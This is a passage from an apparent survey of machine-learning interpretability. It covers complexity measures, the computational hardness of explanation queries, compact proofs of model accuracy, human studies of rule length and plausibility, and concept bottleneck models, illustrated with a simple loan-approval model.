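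The method counts the features a model uses by changing one feature at a time in a sample of cases and checking whether any prediction changes. In the loan model, income matters only for the quarter of applicants with no guarantor and no default, so a sample of 10 would miss it about 6% of the time. In tests on decision trees for house prices, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with samples of 10, and exact with samples of 500.

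These measures, unlike counts of leaves or weights, can compare models of different types. Molnar and colleagues searched six types of model for good ways to predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 points, but it used all 11 features and had an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with straight-line effects, which also had no interactions, had an error of 0.58, and a tree with only four features had an error of 0.59. A developer can use these results to see how much accuracy is lost with each kind of simplicity.

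The scores do not always match what a reader would find simple. On an abalone dataset, a decision tree of depth 2 using one feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0, compared with 1.7 for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) using eight. The tree is easier to follow, but its output rises in steps, which take more straight lines to approximate than a gentle curve does. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore this kind of structure.

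Interaction strength can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either an income or a guarantor, but not both. Knowing about only one of the two doesn't help predict the decision, so the model is 100% interaction, even though its rule fits in one short sentence. The measure also doesn't distinguish interactions between two features from interactions among ten. Separating them soon becomes impractical, since a full decomposition of a model with 30 features has more than a billion terms. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) argues that people can understand a function of many variables as a whole only if nearly all of these terms are zero.

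### Sufficient reasons and minimum changes

An applicant usually wants to know about one decision and may not care how complicated the rest of the model is. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines several questions that someone might ask about a decision. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less time to answer those questions.

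A minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if removing any value would mean the rest no longer fix the output.

An applicant with an income, a guarantor and no recent default, written (1,1,0), is approved. The smallest change that reverses the approval is changing x3 to 1. Losing only the income or only the guarantor would not change the decision. The approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, {x1=1, x3=0} and {x2=1, x3=0}. Minimal sufficient reasons can also differ in size. For an applicant with no income, no guarantor and a recent default, {x3=1} and {x1=0, x2=0} are both minimal, but only the first is the smallest. Reversing this refusal takes two changes.

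Barceló and colleagues also consider counting completions, which means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval. With x3=0 fixed, the loan model approves three of the four completions.

All these answers are properties of the function, so they are the same for the rule, the tree and the weighted sum. The time it takes to find them depends on the type of model:

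| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most k inputs that reverses the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions does the model approve? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

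"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to solve them, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but nobody knows a fast way to show that none exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that solved NP problems instantly, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

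Whether a weighted sum or a tree is simpler depends on the question. Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a weighted sum because each input's contribution is visible. For the applicant (1,1,0), the weights 1, 1 and −2 mean that the absence of a default supports approval with strength 2, and the income and the guarantor with strength 1 each. A program fixes the inputs in order of strength until no setting of the others can bring the total below the threshold, which here takes two inputs. A tree has no such ranking, so a program may have to search through a huge number of combinations of inputs. Counting completions is easy for a tree because a program can add them up branch by branch. For a weighted sum, it means finding how many selections from a list of numbers stay under a limit, which is a well-known hard problem.

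Every question in the table is at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for the other types, because these networks can imitate any logical formula, so a question about one can encode any logic puzzle. Barceló and colleagues also found that, for a restricted kind of network, finding a minimum change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, if a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory holds.

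The running times grow with the size of the model as written, so they still depend on notation. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 conditions. A weighted sum can express this rule with 30 weights. A decision tree must test at least 15 conditions before it can decide any case, so it needs at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree may still be slow for this bank. The way numbers are written also matters. Counting completions for a weighted sum becomes polynomial if the weights are whole numbers written as tally marks, so in practice small weights are manageable and weights with many digits may not be.

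These classes also describe how difficulty grows across all models of a type, including the worst cases. They do not assign a value to one particular model, and a loan model with eight rows is small enough to analyze without an efficient algorithm. Barceló and colleagues compare a formal notion of interpretability with common opinion, without human participants, and do not claim that their notion is definitive.

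### When the simple model is harder to query

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares questions about one decision with questions about the whole model. It defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output for every possible input. For trees, finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time, while finding the smallest reason for a single decision is NP-complete. The pattern is reversed for weighted sums, where the single-decision problem takes polynomial time and the whole-model problem is coNP-complete.

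Trees benefit because every model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, whereas a single decision can have a vast number of minimal reasons. At the bank with 30 conditions, any 15 are enough for approval, so an applicant who meets all 30 has 155,117,520 minimal reasons. The minimal global reason consists of exactly the features that change the output in at least one case, so its size is the exact number of features used, which Molnar and colleagues estimate by sampling.

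For a weighted sum, this number can be smaller than the number of non-zero weights. Suppose the bank adds a fourth yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.1 to the loan unit. The other weights always add up to a whole number, so an extra 0.1 never moves the total from below 0.5 to above it, and the new feature has no effect. With many irregular weights, no known fast method always finds such features.

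Combining simple models can remove their advantage. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. With only two weighted sums, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding a minimum change is NP-complete. The proof builds on the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target. One weighted sum can test only whether a total is at least the target, but a second can test whether it is at most the target, and both tests pass only if the total equals the target.

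If the number of trees is fixed, most of the questions can still be answered in polynomial time, because a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations. A hundred trees with 4 leaves each have about 10⁶⁰, with only 100 more leaves in total. A few deep trees are therefore much easier to query than many shallow ones, a difference that neither the total number of leaves nor the size of each tree would predict. One exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree.

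*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines models that many people regard as interpretable because their score is a sum of single-feature functions. The score's interaction strength is 0, but the functions can be complicated, and some are small neural networks. To check a sufficient reason, a program has to find the highest and lowest value of each function. If every feature has a few possible values, the program can try them all. If the features are continuous, the check is coNP-complete when the functions are neural networks, but takes polynomial time when they are splines, which are smooth curves built from simple polynomials.

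The threshold also affects how hard it is to compute Shapley values, which credit each feature with a share of the output. Computing them takes polynomial time for a spline model's score but is #P-complete for its decisions. Bassan and colleagues suggest sorting continuous inputs into a few ranges and rounding the weights, both of which can turn a hard question into an easy one. But the rounded model may make different decisions, so a developer should check its accuracy again.

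Accepting reasons that hold only with high probability does not necessarily make them easier to find. At the bank, "no recent default" is such a reason, since it leads to approval in three cases out of four. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), earlier work has shown that finding the best reasons of this kind is even harder than an NP-complete problem for some logical classifiers, and that this hardness extends to tree ensembles and neural networks.

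### Compact proofs

A developer who understands how a model works should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. Suppose the loan unit had 29 favourable features with a weight of 1 each, and a weight of −29 for a recent default. A brute-force program would have to run the unit on 2²⁹ inputs, or more than 500 million, to show that it refuses every defaulter. Someone who understands the weights can prove it in one line: the favourable features add up to at most 29, so a defaulter's total is at most 0, which is below the threshold.

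In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure how well people understand a network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and a single attention head, the component that selects which of the numbers to draw on. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

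The researchers found the same simple procedure in the weights of all the models. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each step up in size, then copies what it attends to. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each establishing a lower limit on a model's accuracy. A proof consists of a program that calculates the limit from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. Since running the program makes up nearly all of the proof, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They also counted the "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters that remain if the assumptions behind the proof are correct.

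| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (mean) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof uses the fact that if the model is correct on certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the original list. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case among them. The models are right 99.92% of the time, so the drop in proven accuracy to about 70% comes from these worst-case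 assumptions, not from errors by the models.

A proof exaggerates the model's error when it adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this exaggeration by subtracting the average of one quantity before taking its worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof is about the same length but guarantees only 35% accuracy instead of 70%. Proof length is therefore a poor measure of understanding unless the guaranteed accuracy is considered too.

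Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely. For example, some proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of a number, and they gave tighter guarantees for models in which this was closer to true. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This is moderate evidence that the method can measure an explanation's accuracy as well as its simplicity.

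*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test. A verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The paper lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) under the same method. One advantage of the test is that an explanation can't score well merely because it sounds convincing.

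Proof length still doesn't give each function a single value. Two networks with the same outputs can have very different weights, and one may be much easier to reason about. Researchers also can't know that they have found the shortest proof, so a long proof may reflect their lack of ingenuity.

Larger networks present a more practical difficulty, because every simplification leaves a small error and a proof must allow for the worst combination of these errors unless somebody can explain why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices of their one-layer model separately, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. In that case, a proof about a large model would have to be long even if people understood the model's main mechanism perfectly.

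## Do people understand smaller models better?

Counts of rules, leaves and weights are popular partly because many researchers assume that people find smaller models easier to understand. For a long time, few researchers tested this assumption. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several groups have now given people models of different sizes to read. People usually take longer with the larger ones, but they do not always make more mistakes, and in some domains they find longer rules more convincing.

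### Tables, trees and lists of different sizes

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test whether people understand smaller models better. They compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules about credit scoring by having people complete several tasks with them. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, larger models led to less accurate answers, longer answer times and lower confidence, although the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a model is no longer useful in practice above some level of complexity. They did not report whether the participants knew anything about credit scoring, so Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that a lack of such knowledge might have produced the result.

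The form of the model also mattered. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) note in *Visualizing Rule Sets* that people in the same study performed best with the tables. A table can be larger than other forms of the same model. For example, the full table for the loan model has 8 rows, while its smallest tree has 4 leaves.

Piltaver and colleagues (2016) used only decision trees, so they weren't comparing one notation with another. They varied the structure of the trees and measured how long people took to classify cases, explain classifications, validate statements and discover patterns. They found a clear relationship between a tree's complexity and how well people could use it. On this evidence, trainees at the bank would probably work a little faster with the 4-leaf loan tree than with the 5-leaf one.

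Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) tested simulatability with models that predict house prices. They varied the length of the explanation and whether people could see inside the model. According to the summary by Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, people simulated the model less accurately when the explanation was longer or the model was hidden, and seeing many examples of a hidden model's predictions did not make up for this. A buyer would also want to know when the predicted price is wrong, which is a separate ability from predicting the model's output.

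### The cost of lines, concepts and repetition

A model can grow in several ways, and a single count of its size doesn't show which of them slows readers down. Narayanan and colleagues varied these separately in six online experiments, each with 100 recruits. An imaginary computer system recommended foods for an alien in one version and drugs in the other. Participants saw the alien's circumstances or symptoms, a set of rules and the recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules, which it did half the time.

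The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on knowledge of food or medicine, and they wrote the rules by hand to control exactly what changed. In one rule set, for example, it was windy if the alien was coughing or checking the news, and a later line listed what the alien ate on windy weekends. A participant who saw that the alien was coughing at the weekend had to find the first line, conclude that it was windy, and then find the second.

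Two of the experiments varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10) and the number of terms in the recommendation part of a rule (2 or 5). Two varied the number of new concepts like "windy" from one to five, and whether the rules named each concept or spelled out its meaning wherever it was needed. The last two varied how often the same input conditions appeared, again from one to five times. After the researchers removed people who had failed the practice questions, and one who took more than ten minutes over a question, 452 participants remained. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers:

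| Change to the rules | Food version | Medicine version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the recommendation | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added about half a minute in the food version. The estimates for extra terms are less certain. They are not significant after the researchers' strict correction for multiple tests, and neither is the estimate for repetition in the medicine version. A penalty that weights every word in a model equally would not reflect these differences.

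The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time. In the loan example, their result would favour the wording "approve if there is an income or a guarantor, and no recent default" over a version that first defines "backed" as having an income or a guarantor. Part of the reason may be that each named concept needs its own line. The rule sets in this experiment had three concepts on average, and at 3.8 seconds per line, three extra lines would account for about 11 of the 15 seconds in the food version. Narayanan's group thought the effect was larger than extra lines alone would produce, but by these figures only a few seconds are left to explain.

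Names also had little chance to help in the experiment, because every question involved a new alien with new rules, so participants learned each definition for a single use. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a case where names should help much more, in which a model has to recognise whether an even or odd number of five inputs are 1. A flat rule set needs 16 rules with five conditions each, while a rule set with three intermediate concepts needs only 8 rules with two conditions each. They argue that the second version is much easier to comprehend, but the only psychological evidence they knew of for this came from small trials with logic programs, which had mixed results.

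Accuracy in the alien experiments hardly changed. In the medicine version, it fell slightly as rule sets got longer and rose slightly as the rules introduced more concepts. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and had excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. Under those conditions, people can compensate for a harder task by taking more time. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might keep the same speed and make more mistakes. Participants could also see the rules throughout, which a test of C(S,P) would not allow.

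Lage and colleagues continued this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They used the same kinds of variation and again predicted that named concepts would reduce response time. Yuan and colleagues report more generally that rule size, repeated terms and other kinds of complexity can influence response time, accuracy and confidence across three tasks.

### Order and layout

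The ordered list has the fewest conditions (3) of the rule-based versions of the loan model, but there is some evidence that people find ordered lists harder to use. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, tested models from five learning programs on 66 undergraduates in a machine learning course. Each student received one model from each program and used it to predict the outcome for two credit-card customers.

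The models from the five programs averaged 10, 15, 17, 23 and 35 conditions. Students took less than half as long with the smallest as with either of the two largest. But they were least accurate with the second smallest, which was the only ordered list. Wang suspects that the "else if" between its rules made it harder to follow. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) also found that people were faster and more accurate at describing where a model's decision changes when they had an unordered set of rules instead of a list.

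Wang's comparison is weak evidence about size because the models also differed in form. Wang designed the program that produced the smallest models, and it allows several values in one condition, such as "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon". Counting this as one condition makes the model look smaller than it would in the other programs' notation. Each student also made only two predictions per model, which is a small number for measuring accuracy.

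The layout experiment by Yuan and colleagues avoids this problem because every group read the same rules. When people had to find the most common prediction for given features, aligned columns saved them 19 seconds. That is roughly the time that five extra lines added in the alien food experiment, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. When people had to find the feature values that usually lead to a given prediction, the three aligned layouts saved 7 to 11 seconds. The 303 participants whose answers the researchers analysed were about equally accurate with all the layouts. A developer who wants people to read rules faster may therefore gain more by reformatting the rules than by deleting a few of them.

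### When people prefer the larger model

In a pilot for the layout experiment, the rules used real features such as age to predict diabetes. Participants guessed the answers from what they already knew and paid little attention to the rules. Yuan and colleagues therefore renamed the features after minerals, such as calcium and zinc, and invented a disease. The aliens served the same purpose. These changes let researchers measure how well people read a model, but participants can no longer judge the model using the kind of knowledge that a doctor or loan officer would have.

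Domain experts sometimes want a larger model. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gives a weight to every recorded feature. These explanations listed the features that supported a conclusion and those that counted against it. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) added "supporting factors" to learned rules, meaning features that the rule does not need but that also differ between, say, sick and healthy patients. Medical experts found the longer rules more plausible.

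Fürnkranz and colleagues, who report both studies, explain the preference with Michalski's distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules. The discriminative rule that an animal with a trunk is an elephant identifies elephants by a single condition but describes them poorly. A characteristic rule adds that elephants are heavy, large and grey, with tusks and big ears. These additions are useful to someone who wants to know about elephants, but not to someone who needs to sort animals quickly.

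Similarly, a bank's staff might apply a short loan rule without mistakes but not accept it. The rule would then do well in a test of C(S,P) and badly in a survey of preferences. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from such differences in what the researchers measured.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models they found more understandable. The models came from several programs that learn trees or rules. Some dealt with labour, which the researchers expected the students to know about, and others with contact lenses, which they expected to be unfamiliar. The students found the larger models more understandable for labour and the smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and features helped the students follow the decision in the familiar domain, but in the unfamiliar one only gave them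 more to take in.

This is a reasonable explanation, but two datasets differ in many ways besides familiarity. The students also gave opinions about the models, and people can find a model understandable without being able to apply it. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of software that advises clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much, while short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

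### Rule length and plausibility

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran experiments with paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to find out whether length by itself makes a rule more convincing. They used learning programs to generate pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to about the same number of cases. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how high a city's quality of living is, how common traffic accidents are in a country, or how critics rated a film. They chose these topics so that people would understand the conditions in a rule but could not reliably tell whether the rule was true.

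Participants read a dictionary definition of "plausible" and then rated their preference between the two rules on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. They first had to pass a quiz in which some pairs of rules had the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was no preference. One mushroom pair had a rule with four conditions, about the gills, stalk, ring and spores, and a rule with a single condition about smell. Both rules classified the mushroom as edible.

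In the first experiment, the researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. They measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which compares every judgment with every other. Two judgments agree if the one with the larger difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule, and disagree if it shows the weaker one. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, adjusted for ties. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means people tended to favour longer rules.

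| Domain | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |

People did not significantly prefer the shorter rules in any of the domains. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that short rules are always more plausible, but weaker evidence that people generally prefer long ones. The strongest result comes from only 10 pairs of rules, and the analysis treated each of the 250 judgments as a separate data point, so a few unusual pairs could have had a large influence. The short mushroom rules also tended to rely on a single property such as smell, and people may have distrusted that property rather than the brevity of the rule.

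### The conjunction fallacy and the meaning of "and"

One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

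Pr(feminist and bank teller) ≤ Pr(bank teller)

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller, so the longer description seems more likely. A rule with many fitting conditions could appeal to people for the same reason.

People may also misunderstand the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not just the people who belong to both. A reader who interprets "and" this way in a rule might think that each added condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it can only exclude cases.

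Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They showed new participants the same pairs, but added quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. To pass, participants had to see that this rule could never apply and prefer the other. The share who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for quality of living. Among those who passed, τ fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms, which was still significant, and from 0.20 to −0.03 for quality of living, which was not.

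In the quality-of-living domain, this suggests that much of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and", but the harder quiz may also have removed people who were careless in other ways. The preference in the mushroom domain must also have some other cause.

The comparison with Linda is also limited, because the extra detail in her case is part of the claim people are judging and can only make it less probable. In a rule, the extra condition belongs to the "if" part, and adding it can make the conclusion more probable. The loan model approves two of the four kinds of applicant with a steady income, so the rule "if there is an income, approve" is right half the time. Adding "and no recent default" makes it right every time, so it is not a mistake to trust the longer rule more. In most of the experimental pairs, the rules were about equally reliable, so a preference for the longer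 one was unfounded, but participants could not see this and may have been applying a sensible habit.

### Reliability, relevance and coherence

Rule-learning software often prints how reliable a rule is. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added this information to the film rules. One rule predicted that English-language films are rated as bad. It applied to 995 films and was right about 52% of them. The longer rule for English-language films released in 2010 was right about 53%, but it applied to only 55 films, so the difference means almost nothing.

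When participants saw such figures, the percentage influenced their preferences (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant influence (τ = −0.08). Without the figures, neither had any detectable effect. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases but fit them more closely, so people who see the percentages may favour long rules even when there is little evidence for them.

The researchers then had other online workers rate how relevant individual conditions were, and compared the ratings with the preferences from the first experiment. For quality of living, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition was rated higher (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, preference also correlated with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature (τ = 0.27), but had a weak negative correlation with the average relevance of all its features (τ = −0.11). One convincing condition therefore seems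 to be enough to make a rule appealing, even if its other conditions are weak. A longer rule has more chances to contain such a condition, which may partly explain why people like longer rules. Only 31 people provided the mushroom ratings.

A fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules that mention things they recognise. The researchers used the links to each condition's Wikipedia article to estimate how well known it was, and found no significant relationship with how plausible people found the rules. This may only mean that Wikipedia links are a poor measure of what online workers recognise.

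How well a rule's conditions fit together can matter too. In work by Paulheim, many people trusted rules more when the conditions were related. They would accept that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers. They found the rule less plausible if the second condition was about the number of airlines founded there. Both rules have two conditions, so counting conditions would not distinguish them. Gabriel and colleagues (2014) changed a rule-learning program to favour conditions with related meanings, without a significant loss of accuracy.

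### Program length

Short programs have a similar appeal to short rules, and recent experiments make it possible to test whether people also find them easier to understand. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught online participants a simple language in which coloured blocks steer a robot through a maze. About 60% had never programmed, but after the training they answered around 95% of the test questions correctly.

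Participants then watched pairs of programs run on the same maze and chose the better one. In some pairs, both programs took the same number of steps and could solve about the same number of other mazes, but one used fewer blocks. In the first experiment, which had 198 participants and 3 of these pairs, participants chose the shorter program 89% of the time. In a second experiment, which had 20 of these pairs, they chose it 66% of the time.

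The second experiment also asked a separate group which program would solve more mazes. They chose the shorter program only 44% of the time, although the two were about equally capable. People thus tended to think that the shorter program was better but that the longer one would solve more mazes.

Neither question measures whether people understood the short programs better. Bigelow and Ullman came closer to measuring this with another set of pairs. The two programs in each pair were equally long and behaved the same way on the maze participants saw, but one could solve far more mazes than the other. When asked which program solved more, participants chose correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The programs had at most eight blocks, not counting a block that repeats the others. Even a very short program can be hard to assess if readers have to imagine how it would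 behave on cases they can't see.

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty directly, though for a different task. Their 389 participants had to discover 100 hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial, a participant saw an input list, typed a prediction and then saw the correct output. Average accuracy over 11 trials ranged from 4% for the hardest rule to 87% for the easiest.

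Rule's group found that the difficulty of discovering a rule depends on both the length of its program and the length of the instructions for building that program from the examples, which they call a metaprogram. One rule repeats every number, so that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2, and nearly everyone discovered it within three examples. Another rule outputs the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. Its metaprogram is very short, because it only has to memorise the examples, line them up and keep what they have in common. But the resulting program is long, and about half the participants never found the rule.

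A computer model that used both lengths matched human learning better than versions that used only one. However, both lengths depend on which basic operations the researchers put into the language. People's accuracy was well above 50% on adding up a list, finding its largest number and reversing it, but the model failed on all three because its language had no suitable shortcut for them. Most adults already know these operations, so the rules are short for them.

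These results concern how hard it is to find a rule, rather than to follow one. Half of the participants could not discover the rule "third, second, first, then 4, then fifth and seventh" from examples, but anyone who reads it, including those participants, can apply it to a new list in a few seconds.

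## Why does a symbolic or deductive part make reverse engineering possible?

To reverse engineer a model is to work out from the finished model what procedure it carries out. This is slow for a neural network. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three small circuits, even though they had trained the networks to be easy to read. It is much faster if the model computes its output from symbols, which are discrete units with stated meanings that combine by fixed rules. The argument for this has four steps:

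- The symbols form a finite vocabulary, so there is a known point in the calculation where a person can stop and read the model's state. With three yes-or-no facts, only eight states are possible.
- The rules of combination are fixed, so the symbols determine the output. Once a person knows the symbols, nothing else about the input matters.
- A derivation, which is a list of logical steps that ends in a conclusion, records which symbols the model used.
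- A person can therefore go back from a conclusion to its premises, change one of them and predict the new output before running the model.

The loan model shows how this works. It has two rules:

- Rule 1: approve(X) if income(X) and not default(X)
- Rule 2: approve(X) if guarantor(X) and not default(X)

Suppose Ana has a guarantor, no steady income and no recent default. The derivation of her approval is:

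1. guarantor(Ana), from her file
2. not default(Ana), because her file shows no recent default
3. approve(Ana), from lines 1 and 2 by rule 2.

Income does not appear in the derivation, so finding a steady job would not change the decision. Losing the guarantor would remove line 1, and because Rule 1 doesn't apply to Ana, the model would then refuse her. Checking Rule 1 matters because an applicant with both an income and a guarantor has two derivations, and losing the guarantor breaks only one of them. Predicting what happens when a premise disappears therefore requires all the derivations, even though one is enough to justify a decision.

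A refusal has no derivation, because the model refuses everyone whom neither rule approves. To find out what would have to differ, a program searches backwards. It takes each rule that ends in approval and compares its conditions with the file. Suppose Ben has a guarantor and a recent default but no steady income:

| Rule | Conditions Ben meets | Conditions that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
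| Rule 1 | none | steady income, no recent default |
| Rule 2 | guarantor | no recent default |

Ben's easiest way to get approved is to wait until his default is no longer recent. If a condition were itself the conclusion of another rule, the program would search that rule in the same way.

Here the inputs are already symbols. Real applicants send bank statements, letters and scanned forms. Researchers usually use a neural network to turn these into symbols such as "income", "guarantor" and "default", and the argument then applies only to the steps after the network.

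### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. One part predicts a set of named concepts from the raw input, and the other predicts the output from those concepts alone. At the bank, the concept part would take the scanned documents and score each of the three facts, and the output part would turn the scores into a decision. Developers need training examples that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the outcome. They can then take an existing network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty for any difference between each unit's value and its concept label.

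Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches the output part from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches the concept part first, and then teaches the output part from its predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once, by minimising the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts.

They tested the models on 36,369 knee x-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray models predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives their root-mean-square error:

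| Model | X-rays, error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers gave each bird species a typical background in training and then changed the backgrounds for the test, the joint model was wrong 48% of the time and the ordinary network 63%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the concept part is less likely to rely on any of them.

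A user can also correct a concept and let the output part recalculate. Replacing two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's labels, so the test only simulated corrections by radiologists, who might make mistakes.

Correcting the concepts, by replacing their predicted values with the true ones, slightly increased the error when joint training gave the concepts little weight. In that model, the output part must have used the unit named "bone spurs" as a measure of something else. Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the concepts and on the task is not enough to tell whether corrections will work.

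The output part is also less symbolic than the loan rules. For the x-rays, it is a small three-layer neural network, so a person can change a concept but has to run the model to see the effect. For the birds, it is one weighted sum per species, which is easier to follow, although each sum has 112 terms.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written caption, which is the only information about the image that a text classifier receives. This connects the caption to the answer more firmly than reasons that a system writes beside its answer. The paper tests the connection on images from the 20 classes that the model most often gets wrong. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a dataset of flowers, which shows that the classifier responds to the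 words. But choosing the concept required knowing the correct class, so a user who doesn't know the flower should expect a smaller gain.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) also describes an intervention in which the user edits the raw input to make a concept appear or disappear. At the bank, this would mean removing the guarantor's letter from the scanned documents instead of changing the guarantor score. This test is harder because the concept part must also respond correctly.

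### DeepProbLog

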